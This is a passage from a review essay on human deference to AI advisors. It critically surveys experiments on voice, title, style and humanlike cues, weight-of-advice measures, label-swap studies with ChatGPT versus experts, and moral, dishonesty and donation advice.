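Jones and Zellou's experiment was larger than the 1997 original, but it doesn't settle whether the stereotype persists. If it does, the female voice should have an advantage on relationships and the male voice on technology. The competence ratings differed in that direction, but chance could easily produce such a difference (p = 0.11). The facts were also new, and students could read them as well as hear them, which may have made the voice less important. Jones and Zellou cite a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likable but less competent than a male-voiced one. The stereotype may have weakened since 1997, but showing that it has gone would take a larger sample.

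The same experiment did find a bias about accents. Half of the students heard American voices, and the others heard voices with a Castilian Spanish accent. Those who heard the Spanish accent rated the tutor as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful. They remembered the facts about as well, so trouble following the lesson probably doesn't explain the lower ratings. An accent can be evidence about a person's upbringing, though rarely about their expertise, but a synthetic voice has whatever accent someone chose for it.

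### Six kinds of expertise cue

Liew and Tan (2021), in *Social cues and implications for designing expert and competent artificial agents*, reviewed 63 experiments, published between 2005 and July 2021, on cues that make a machine seem expert. The machines included chatbots, voice assistants, robots and animated characters. Liew and Tan sorted the cues into six classes. The examples in the table below illustrate the classes, and the last column gives a rough view of when each cue would be real evidence of competence.

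| Class | Example | When it would be real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | A male or female voice | Almost never |
| Appearance | An attractive face, or one that blinks | Almost never |
| Social prestige | The title "manager" instead of "representative" | If the company reserves the title for a better system |
| Specialization | A label such as "wine advisor" | If the developer built or tested the system for that field |
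| Communication style | "Definitely" instead of "perhaps" | If the system sounds surer when it is more often right |
| Information quality | Relevant, complete answers with reasons | Usually |

The differences in the last column matter more to the question of deference than the six names do. Someone who trusts a chatbot more because its answers are complete and well reasoned is judging its work, as a careful person should with any source. This is belief based on evidence, even though the review counts information quality as a cue, like a voice or a face. The early classes in the table are better tests of a social script because they give almost no evidence about the quality of the advice.

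Cues unrelated to a machine's accuracy can still strongly affect how users judge it. In *Brains or Beauty*, an experiment on animated agents, users' judgments of an agent's accuracy and trustworthiness depended more on its attractiveness than on its reliability. Users acted on their trust in a reliable agent only when it was also attractive.

### Job titles

Developers can choose an AI's job title almost freely. Yanit's *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (2025) compares two mental health chatbots, Wysa and JoBot, which do nearly the same things. Their companies call one a coach and the other a psychologist. Similarly, one medical chatbot is called an "assistant" and another an "AI Doctor".

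*Let me transfer you to our AI-based manager* (Jeon, 2022) tested whether an AI's job title affects how people respond to it. Across three experiments, people read about a customer service encounter, and in some cases also used a working chatbot. They found an AI manager more likable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than an AI representative, and intended more strongly to buy the products it recommended. They were also more impressed when an AI representative transferred them to the AI manager than when a human representative did.

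The title therefore raised participants' opinion of the AI, as it would for a person, but not quite in the way CASA would suggest. Participants also thought more highly of the AI manager than of a human manager. If they had only been applying a script for managers, the human should have benefited at least as much. Perhaps people expect little of a human customer service manager, or the title and the belief that machines are accurate reinforced each other.

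Yanit tested whether giving an AI a higher title helps in every kind of task, using three experiments with 300 to 308 people each and a survey-based study of 309. An earlier group of 313 had judged how critical each task was, meaning how personal it was and how much harm a failure could do. They rated running a smart home and organizing work tasks lowest, tutoring in the middle, and managing credit highest. For the low and middle tasks, people were more willing to use an AI with a title such as "manager" or "teacher" than one called an "assistant". But for managing credit, they preferred the assistant and thought the AI with the higher title was less competent.

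A title that helps with reminders but hurts with debt is an unreliable way to produce deference. The reason for the reversal is less clear. Yanit argues that high stakes make people anxious, so they fall back on mental shortcuts, look for a helper, and resent a machine that seems to rank above them. Langer's photocopier experiment suggests instead that people think more when more is at stake, in which case they might see an inflated title as a sales pitch. Both explanations predict the reversal, and the experiments don't clearly distinguish them. Credit also differs from tutoring in more than its stakes, since people already associate it with banks that judge them.

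Willingness to use a service is also an odd measure of whether people regard it as an expert. Someone may pick the assistant for their finances because they intend to make the decisions themselves. Preferring the humbler title would then mean preferring a tool, and the reversal would mean that people want to defer less when the decision is important. This is an interpretation, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "assistant" better than an explanation based on competition for status.

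### Confidence and warmth

A machine can also sound like an expert without a title. In the Stanford experiment on personality, the dominant computer, Max, told people, "You should definitely rate the flashlight higher." The submissive one, Linus, suggested that "perhaps the flashlight should be rated higher". Only dominant people were more impressed by Max than by Linus.

In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a student thesis at the University of Washington, Su compared a precise style with a supportive one. The 227 American participants read about a woman who asked a chatbot either about a security alert on her Google account or about wearing a mask on the bus. The precise chatbot answered the security question with a numbered list of steps, while the supportive one began by expressing understanding. Both gave the same advice, and the situation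 was either risky or fairly safe.

People who considered the chatbot competent, reliable and professional were more likely to say they would follow its advice, whatever the risk. Those who felt that it cared were more likely to say so only when the risk was low. This suggests that people facing a serious decision want competence from an advisor more than comfort. However, precise wording did little to make the chatbot seem competent, and supportive wording made it seem more caring, so both styles were weak ways to get people to follow risky advice.

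The thesis is better evidence about the styles than about trust. Su assigned the styles at random but measured trust rather than manipulating it, so people who already liked the advice may have rated the chatbot as competent for that reason. Anna's age also varied with the risk, from her sixties or seventies in the risky versions to a college senior in the safer ones, and some participants may have thought that an older woman should be more careful. Participants were also reading someone else's conversation, and it is easy to approve of advice that another person has to act on.

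### Seeming expert and being followed

These experiments mostly measured impressions and intentions. On average, a robot's face and manner increase people's trust only slightly, so designers may not be able to count on that trust to affect people's decisions. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined research published up to May 2020 in two meta-analyses. They searched for work on chatbots and voice assistants as well as robots, and compared the most humanlike version of each machine with the most machinelike.

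Across 44 studies with 4,147 participants, humanlike cues correlated with trust at 0.14 to 0.17, roughly a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The effect on *social presence*, the feeling of being with somebody, was similar, at 0.17 to 0.18 across 25 studies. Each result is a range because some studies reported only that an effect was not significant, so Xu and colleagues calculated the average once with those effects set to zero and once without them.

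Some cues did better than others. For trust, the ranges were as follows.

| Cue | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Movement | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Face, including gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Language | 0.22 |
| Voice | 0.13 |
| Overall appearance | 0.10 to 0.12 |

Lombard and Xu ranked a human voice and a human shape above language in their theory. These averages don't support that order for trust, but they do support the importance Lombard and Xu gave to faces and gestures. The result for language is the most relevant to a text chatbot, because language is the only cue on the list that it has. The very large effect of faces on social presence, a correlation of 0.69, is weak evidence because it comes from one study of 24 people.

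Xu and colleagues also left out five articles that measured trust through behavior, such as how people divided resources with a robot. Their averages therefore concern what people report about a machine, and people may say they trust it without doing what it recommends.

Credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness, and the advisor that seems most expert is not always the one people trust most. In *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2017), an advisor tried to persuade people to change their choices in a game. The advisor was a text message with no robot, a robot with elementary social cues, or a robot with advanced ones. People chose the robot with advanced cues as the most expert advisor and the text message as the one they trusted most.

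A possible reason is that the game made the advisor's motive visible. Each version was trying to change the person's mind, and a robot with an expressive manner may have looked more like a salesman. Plain text gives fewer signs that someone is trying to influence the reader. If so, the gap between expertise and trust might narrow for an advisor whom people had asked for help.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) summarizes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, which give the clearest sign that humanlike cues can make people less likely to follow an AI's advice. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The more humanlike they considered the AI, the less often they changed their answers to agree with it. In the second, the AI had a voice and the questions were moral ones, such as what to do when a restaurant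 has charged too little. People liked the humanlike voice better but listened more to the robotic one.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to a belief that machines are more objective than people, which is close to Sundar's machine heuristic. That explains the trivia result well, since a trivia question has one correct answer and people expect machines to know it. It is harder to apply to the restaurant bill, where nobody can look up what honesty requires and accuracy seems irrelevant. Perhaps people took the robotic voice to be impartial, or a friendly voice on a moral question sounded like a peer with an opinion no better than their own. The trivia finding is also partly a correlation, because it relies on how humanlike each person considered the AI. People who doubted its answers may have seen it as more human because it seemed fallible.

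In the third experiment, people played a prisoner's dilemma with an AI. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Over time, people became less likely to cooperate with the humanlike AI, while cooperation with the robotic AI stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted this, expecting people to retaliate when a humanlike partner failed to cooperate.

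Retaliation is a social response, so this result supports CASA even though the humanlike cues reduced cooperation. People punish a partner they feel has betrayed them, but few would punish a tool such as a thermostat. The experiment also did not test expertise, since the AI was a rival with its own payoffs and gave no advice. So the humanlike cues may have reduced compliance for different reasons in different experiments. In the last experiment, a driving simulation with a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of AI. Georgia Tech nevertheless concludes that the humanlike version was less effective across all four experiments.

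Based on this evidence, designers might reasonably choose a machinelike manner for a system that needs people to evacuate a building or follow a robotic guide dog. But the evidence is too narrow to show that a chatbot should sound like a machine whenever its advice is good. The experiments cover trivia, a small matter of honesty, a game and a car, and none involves a long conversation about the person's own life.

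### Opinions and procedures

The kind of help people want may matter more than any of these cues. An earlier Georgia Tech study than Scott-Sharoni's, *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* (Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao, 2002), compared the two. It gave 39 undergraduates two tasks to do with the help of a talking computer agent. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled what the agent said, so that the poor speech recognition of the time could not spoil the results.

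In the travel task, which called for judgments, students advised a friend who was flying overseas for the first time. They chose six of 12 items for the friend to pack and ranked them. The agent then recommended moving four of the items, agreed with the position of the other two, and explained its reasons. Students could revise their lists afterwards. In the editing task, which called for facts, the agent served as a talking manual. Students corrected a document in an unfamiliar text editor and could ask the agent for any keystrokes they had forgotten.

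The agent had one of three appearances. Some students saw a three-dimensional face that blinked, moved its head and changed expression. Others saw the same face with only its mouth moving, and one student found it "creepy that it didn't blink". The rest saw a picture of a light bulb.

Appearance did not significantly affect the students' rankings, their editing time or any of their ratings. The kind of task changed several of their impressions, as these totals across the three appearances show.

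| Students' reactions | After the travel task | After the editing task |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the agent had a personality | 19 of 38 | 1 of 34 |
| Thought the agent was intelligent | 29 of 37 | 18 of 30 |
| Agreement that it was worthwhile (1 is strongest) | 2.35 | 1.57 |
| Agreement that it was intrusive (1 is strongest) | 3.24 | 3.76 |

Seven of the 12 students who got travel advice from the light bulb thought it had a personality, as did seven of the 14 who got it from the animated face. One student called the agent intelligent because it "was giving opinions as opposed to facts". Although the agent had every answer in the editing task, students thought it knew about editing commands and little else. Its opinions on packing made it seem to understand travel more broadly, even to some students who disagreed with them.

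Many students also followed the travel advice. They changed the position of about 83% of the items the agent suggested moving, but also of about 46% of those it had endorsed. Moving one item on a list pushes others up or down, so the lower figure shows how much of the reshuffling was a side effect. The large gap between the two figures is a better sign of the agent's influence. Students may have found the agent's reasons persuasive, and one said it had raised points they hadn't thought of. Another trusted it "because she said she was an experienced traveler". The agent, whether a light bulb or a synthetic face, had never traveled, so this student was responding to an expertise cue that wasn't based on real experience.

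These results suggest that the same system can seem like a tool or an advisor depending on the request. Students readily asked for the kind of answer a tool gives, such as which keys move a paragraph, making 6.5 such requests each on average. They needed the answers and relied on them, but almost none saw a personality behind them. When the agent offered judgments, students were more inclined to see a character with a mind of its own, but they also found it less worthwhile and more of a nuisance. Few replied to it in more than a few words.

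Catrambone and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the agent's behavior along with the task, which makes the two tasks harder to compare. In the travel task, the agent volunteered its views, greeted students by name and said it wished it were going on the trip too. In the editing task, it spoke only when asked. Some of the personality that students noticed must have come from the greeting and the joke about the trip, and uninvited criticism would seem intrusive on any subject. With 12 to 14 students for each appearance, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the face.

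The two kinds of help also differ in how easily people can check them. A student who pressed the wrong keys would have seen at once that the text had not moved, but could not test the agent's views on packing, so a claim to be an experienced traveler could influence the student more there. To find out how much of the difference comes from asking for a judgment, an experiment would have to keep the agent's manner the same and include some judgments people could check and some facts they could not.

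## Experiments that change only who the advice is said to come from

The computer agent's claim to be an experienced traveler came with a greeting and a joke, which may also have influenced the students. Researchers can isolate the effect of such a claim by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the stated source, for example from "AI chatbot" to "expert". If people follow the advice equally under both labels, they may be treating the AI as an expert, or they may be ignoring the source.

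### Measuring how far advice moves people

Many of these experiments use the judge-advisor method, which psychologists developed in the 1990s. The participant, or judge, makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then makes a final one. Suppose the person with the job offer guesses that the new commute would take 40 minutes, reads that it would take 60, and settles on 50. The weight of advice is then:

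weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who considers the advisor exactly as reliable as themselves has reason to average the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.5. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, counts using advice as trusting behavior because the person risks a worse estimate than their own. This holds only if they are free to ignore the advice and have something to lose.

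The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. If the advisor had also said 40 minutes, the person might have become much more confident, but the measure would not show it. The formula is also unstable when the two numbers are close. Someone who starts at 40, reads 41 and settles on 43 gets a weight of 3. People who move away from the advice get a negative weight, which researchers often replace with zero. Averages can mislead too, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice, or one in which half adopted it and half ignored it. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, therefore also analyzed separately whether people moved at all and how far they moved. When the advice was further from the first estimate, people were more likely to use it, but those who did moved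 a smaller share of the way.

When advice is written in prose, researchers need a different way to measure how much people use it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and measured how closely their plans resembled an AI's suggestions. The researchers had removed an important step from each suggested plan. People who relied on the AI wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step, and seeing the advice raised their confidence in the AI and in themselves. The resemblance shows that people used the AI's text, but they may have copied it to save typing rather than because they respected the AI.

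### Aversion and appreciation before chatbots

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's judgment than to a person's. Both findings can be true, because people may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see an error. According to Fu and Hanaki's review, Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that aversion was stronger for subjective tasks than for objective ones.

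Prahl found that people were generally less happy with advice from automation than with advice from a human, thought it was lower quality, and judged an automated advisor more harshly after bad advice. These reactions were stronger when the automation had replaced a human advisor. People can still use advice from a source they dislike, as the title of one of Prahl's chapters, "Utilized but Despised", suggests.

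*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Of the features examined, only information suggesting how good the advice was independently predicted how much weight people gave it. So in ordinary judge-advisor experiments, people care who is advising them, at least when they learn something about the advisor's quality.

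### Chatbots, experts and peers

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, ran an early label-swap experiment with generative AI. In April 2023, 118 undergraduates at Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. For each question, they assigned probabilities to the four possible answers, saw which one the advisor recommended, and could then revise their probabilities. All the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but Zhang told some students that it came from an "expert" and others from an "AI chatbot". Some students also saw a written justification. After each question, students learned the correct answer and their score, and high scorers could win money.

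This experiment measures the weight of advice as the share of the remaining distance to certainty that a student moves after seeing the advice. A student whose confidence in the recommended answer rises from 40% to 70% has moved 30 of the possible 60 points, a weight of 0.5. The label made no significant difference, although Zhang had predicted that students would give the chatbot more weight than the expert. When the advice came without a justification, students gave the chatbot a weight of about 0.33 and the expert about 0.03 less. The uncertainty in that difference is roughly 0.12 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed an advantage for either source equal to about a third of the total weight.

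Students did respond to the advisor's record. Zhang estimated how accurate each student would consider the advisor, given its answers so far. For each rise of ten percentage points in this estimate, students gave about 0.06 more weight to the "AI chatbot" and 0.05 more to the "expert". They also gave about 0.06 more weight to advice on subjects they were uncomfortable with. Students who had used chatbots more gave the "AI chatbot" more weight, though this result was only just significant, and their experience made no clear difference to the weight they gave the "expert". Since a run of correct answers increased the advisor's influence and the title alone did not detectably do so, this pattern looks more like belief based on evidence than like a script for experts.

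The chatbot was still new to many of these students, and later models are much better at such questions, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much weight students would give a chatbot now. Fu and Hanaki also found signs that the reputation of AI can change quickly. Students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an older language model, and estimated how much of each a human had written. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. A later experiment added estimates from linguistic experts.

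Students relied more on ChatGPT and on the linguists than on their peers. They relied on the linguists less than students relied on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but more than students relied on ChatGPT in the later one. Fu and Hanaki attribute this drop in reliance on ChatGPT to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text. More than the label differed between sources, because each supplied its own estimates and ChatGPT's were better than the peers'. But the comparison with peers is especially informative because it shows that students distinguished between sources and treated ChatGPT more like the experts than like other students.

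Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, controlled the quality of the advice more tightly. They asked people to choose which columns of an unfamiliar dataset to use in a business report. Participants could request up to ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant. The software attributed these to an AI model, a human expert well regarded in industry, a group of analysts in the participant's own organization, or no one. A fifth group of participants received no suggestions.

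The source affected when people used the suggestions and how they checked them. People trusted the AI less than the expert beforehand, but afterwards the AI group reported both more benefit from the guidance and more regret about relying on it. A single measure of reliance would have missed this combination. Perhaps people feel more responsible for a bad choice when a machine suggested it, since following a respected expert is easier to defend. However, only the expert came with a reputation, so the labels differed in more than whether the source was human.

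If Reeves and Nass are right that tired or busy people stop treating a machine as a tool, people should defer to it more under strain. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, tested something close to this with a game about trusting another player. Advice came from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the rest, and the second block of trials added time pressure. Neither the source nor the time pressure had a significant effect on how often people took the advice, and the pressure didn't change how they responded to the two sources. Because the pressure always came second, practice could have canceled out its effect. The human advisor wasn't an expert, so even a precise result would not have shown that people treated ChatGPT as one.

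### Moral advice with and without reasons

Students in Zhang's experiment could see how often the advisor was right, but nobody can do this with moral advice, because there is no answer key. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked whether people follow such advice because the chatbot gives good arguments. Participants judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five people. They first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The analysis covered the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so the results can't be due to people overlooking the label.

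The table gives the percentage who thought it would be right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

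The advice had a very large effect, and the arguments did not make it larger. Krügel and colleagues also found no significant difference between the moral advisor and ChatGPT, but they tested advice to push and advice not to push separately. The moral advisor was slightly more influential in both cases. A rough calculation combining the two gives the moral advisor an advantage of about ten percentage points, which is borderline statistically significant. In the earlier experiment they built on, the effect was 55 points for the moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT. People may therefore have given the human a little more weight, though they followed both.

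Participants then rated the advice and the advisor from 0 to 6. Among those who had followed advice that came with an argument, ChatGPT scored lower than the moral advisor on moral authority (2.79 against 3.19), but its advice scored higher on plausibility (4.31 against 3.79), although the wording was identical. Krügel and colleagues infer that people follow advice to escape an unpleasant dilemma and justify it to themselves afterwards, telling themselves that the argument was good if they can't point to the advisor's authority. This fits the ratings, but people may also have expected less of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised. *Justification optional*, the published version of the paper, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

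*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each of six such cases and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Selfish advice led to answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, and the named source made no significant difference. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two sources were equally influential, because the uncertainty about the difference between them is almost as large as the effect of the advice.

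People thought the philosopher was more reliable than ChatGPT, and more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but they rated the advice as equally good. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four further studies of over 2,600 participants, in which people trusted human moral advisors more even when the AI gave the same advice. So how much people say they trust a moral advisor can differ from how much the advisor affects their judgments.

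The second study by Landes and colleagues is more informative about deference because it varied the advisor's record. The 490 participants gave their opinion on a dilemma and then asked an experimental chatbot, "AdviceAI", for help with problems of their own choosing. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest useless ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the good version's quality at 38 and the bad version's at −33. Both groups then read the same sensible advice on the original dilemma and could revise their opinion.

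The bad record did not reduce the advisor's influence. If anything, people moved slightly further after advice from the discredited version, and the results are consistent with a loss of at most about a fifth of its influence. An expert would surely lose more than that after recommending interpretive dance to a struggling manager. People also raised their rating of the bad version to about zero once it gave a sensible answer, which suggests they were judging each reply on its own.

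In the third study, 663 people used the good version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice in one of three forms. The advice came with good reasons, with only a neutral summary of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. The good reasons moved people about 10 points toward the selfish option and the recommendation without reasons about 7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and treat it with caution.

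Both papers found that good reasons added little or nothing to a bare recommendation, but only Landes and colleagues tried absurd reasons. They suggest that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then accept it because the advisor recommended it. Advice with good reasons or no reasons passes this check, while advice that calls a laptop sentient fails. This would limit the claim by Krügel and colleagues that people accept any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. But a choice about a laptop is much less distressing than one about killing a stranger, so people may feel less need to escape it. Testing absurd reasons in the bridge case would help distinguish the two explanations.

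Another possibility is that the reasons were already obvious. Anyone can see that five lives are more than one in the trolley case, and that $300 is more than $200 in the laptop case, where even the "no reasons" version repeated the two prices. People learn almost nothing from such reasons, but they learn from an absurd one that something has gone wrong with the advisor. Reasons do seem to matter more when they contain new information. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave more weight to advice that came with an explanation, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. In Zhang's experiment, written justifications did not significantly raise the average weight students gave to advice, but they helped students tell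 correct advice from incorrect advice.

Wolff, in a dissertation, also found that AI and human advice had about the same influence, first on nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others and then on everyday moral decisions. Advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, but utilitarian advice, which favors the best overall outcome, had little effect. If people had simply been deferring to whoever advised them, both kinds of advice should have worked.

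All these dilemmas are also limited as tests of trust. Participants lose nothing by giving a different opinion about a stranger on a bridge, so agreeing with the advice isn't trusting behavior in Prahl's sense. They might also guess that the researchers expect the advice to matter and change their answers to match.

### Advice on honesty and sharing

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested advice in a game with real money at stake. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, for which they could earn £0.50 per point. Only the participant knew the true number, so researchers could detect lying only in the average, which should be 3.5 if everyone is honest. Most participants first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. People had written some of it, and GPT-J, an openly available language model, had generated the rest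 after training on the human advice. Some participants were told who had written their advice. The others were told only that a human or an AI was equally likely to have written it, and when asked to guess which, they did no better than chance.

People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. When participants did not know who had written the advice, being advised to lie raised the average to 4.59 if the author was an AI and 4.58 if the author was human. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, with averages of 4.00 and 3.92. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie left the average almost unchanged at 4.61.

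The advice moved people only when it recommended what paid best, which suggests that they wanted an excuse. Advice from someone they respected as an expert should have moved them in both directions. Participants' ratings of responsibility fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 ("the advisor is fully responsible"), the average was 28 for an AI advisor and 27 for a human one. People mostly blamed themselves, but they shifted about as much blame to a language model as to a person. An excuse doesn't require a competent advisor, which would explain why the source made little difference.

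Other people may be less willing to accept the excuse. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but punished both groups equally. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026), in *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, have registered related studies, one of which will ask 950 people how acceptable it is to keep most of $10 after being advised to.

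*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that the source of advice makes no difference. Participants played three games in which they could cooperate or share money. Both human and AI advice made people more cooperative and generous, but human advice had a larger effect. It raised the probability of choosing the best joint strategy in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to a shared fund by 19%, and gifts to another player by 8%. Players also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

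However, the advice differed in content as well as source. The human advice was more specific and dealt more with social norms, while the AI advice focused on risk and strategy. Babin and Chauhan's materials for *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) also show that in at least one version of the experiment, players chose which kind of advice to read. People who choose human advice may already be more inclined to cooperate.

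In the stag hunt, players also have a good reason to care whether advice comes from a human. Each player chooses Blue or Yellow. Yellow always pays 50 tokens, while Blue pays 100 if the other player also chooses it and nothing otherwise. The human advisor had just played the game, so their recommending Blue is evidence that other players think Blue is a good idea and will choose it too. A chatbot's recommendation is weaker evidence of what the other player will do. Someone could therefore follow the human more closely without thinking that the human reasons better.

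### Deciding for oneself and judging from outside

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis meant to explain why studies disagree about human and AI advice. People who had to accept or reject a recommendation generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to follow it. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant, such as when it had little relevance to the person's own life.

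Knowledge at Wharton reports that participants in a blind comparison at the Wharton School preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice 59.6% of the time over advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a *New York Times* column on ethics. They judged the advice as bystanders, without knowing who wrote it or having to live with it. The result shows that a chatbot can write advice that people like, but not that they would follow it if they knew a chatbot wrote it.

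This distinction explains some of the results on moral advice, because people who say what should happen on a bridge, or to somebody else's laptop, are close to being bystanders. It explains the die-rolling game less well, because those participants made their own decisions for money and still responded equally to both sources. Perhaps £3 was too little to make the decision feel important, especially as only one participant in ten would receive it. The meta-analysis is also hard to reconcile with the review by Zhou and colleagues, in which people took advice from artificial agents as readily as from humans. The agents in that review performed as well as the humans, so a preference for humans elsewhere may partly reflect a belief that humans perform better.

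The preference may have little to do with expertise. The American Marketing Association attributes the result on health plans to people's sense that human advisors are more empathetic and trustworthy. A patient could think an AI knows more medicine and still want a doctor who appears to care whether the plan works. Opinions and behavior can also differ in the opposite direction. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in live conversations about donations, people rated the AI more highly but gave no differently.

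### When the label makes no difference

If people change their judgments equally after advice from a "chatbot" and an "expert", they may consider the two equally good advisors. Or they may not care who is speaking, because the advice looks reasonable, gives them an excuse or reminds them of something they already half believed. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment also needs a source that people have reason to discount. People who think of the chatbot as an expert should give that source less weight than the other two, while people who don't care about the source should follow all three equally.

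By this test, the stated source mattered when people judged how much of an article a human had written. They relied less on other students than on either ChatGPT or linguists, so they treated ChatGPT somewhat like an expert on that task, though less so within a short time. Zhang's students gave more weight to advisors with better records, whatever the label. In both cases, people could reasonably believe that some sources were more accurate than others, so they need not have been following a social script.

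The evidence on moral advice suggests that people are indifferent to its source. A chatbot that had just given ridiculous advice was as persuasive as one that had been helpful, as long as its next answer seemed sensible. People thought more highly of the philosopher, but this had no clear effect on their judgments. They deferred in the sense that they accepted a recommendation without needing reasons for it, but they weren't deferring to an expert. To test this, researchers could attribute the same advice about the laptop to a philosopher, a chatbot, a ten-year-old and a coin toss. If people followed the coin as readily as the philosopher, the chatbot's equal influence wouldn't show that they treat it as an expert.

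## Experiments with live chatbot conversations

In most label-swap experiments, participants read a few fixed sentences of advice and cannot reply. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer can object that the commute is worse than it looks, ask why the pay should matter so much, and get a new answer that takes both points into account. *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2025) lists four features that make a tool interactive: a two-way exchange, responses that depend on what the user types, speed, and signals other than words, such as text that appears one word at a time.

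A live exchange could make people defer more or less. A user who asks for the chatbot's reasons may discover that they are bad. But a chatbot can also keep offering reasons until one suits the user, or drop its own recommendation and adopt the user's. Experiments with live conversations are harder to interpret because every participant gets different advice. If people respond differently to a chatbot and a human, the cause may be what each of them wrote rather than what people think of AI.

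### Higher ratings, similar donations

Maier and colleagues compared AI and human advisors in live chats about a decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. Those with an advisor named a provisional amount before the chat. Of the 572 people in the final sample, about 420 made a donation decision, and the others served as the human advisors.

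| | Chatbot | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Advisor's words per conversation | 525 | 65 | |
| Length of conversation, in minutes | 4.1 | 5.2 | |
| Advisor affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Advisor suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |
| Rated rationality, from 1 to 7 | 5.82 | 4.45 | |
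| Rated trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | |

People rated the chatbot much more highly, by 0.98 standard deviations for rationality, 0.92 for trustworthiness, and nearly as much for how convincing the advice was. They also asked the chatbot more questions about the charity and about ethics, and were more likely to ask it for advice. But donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

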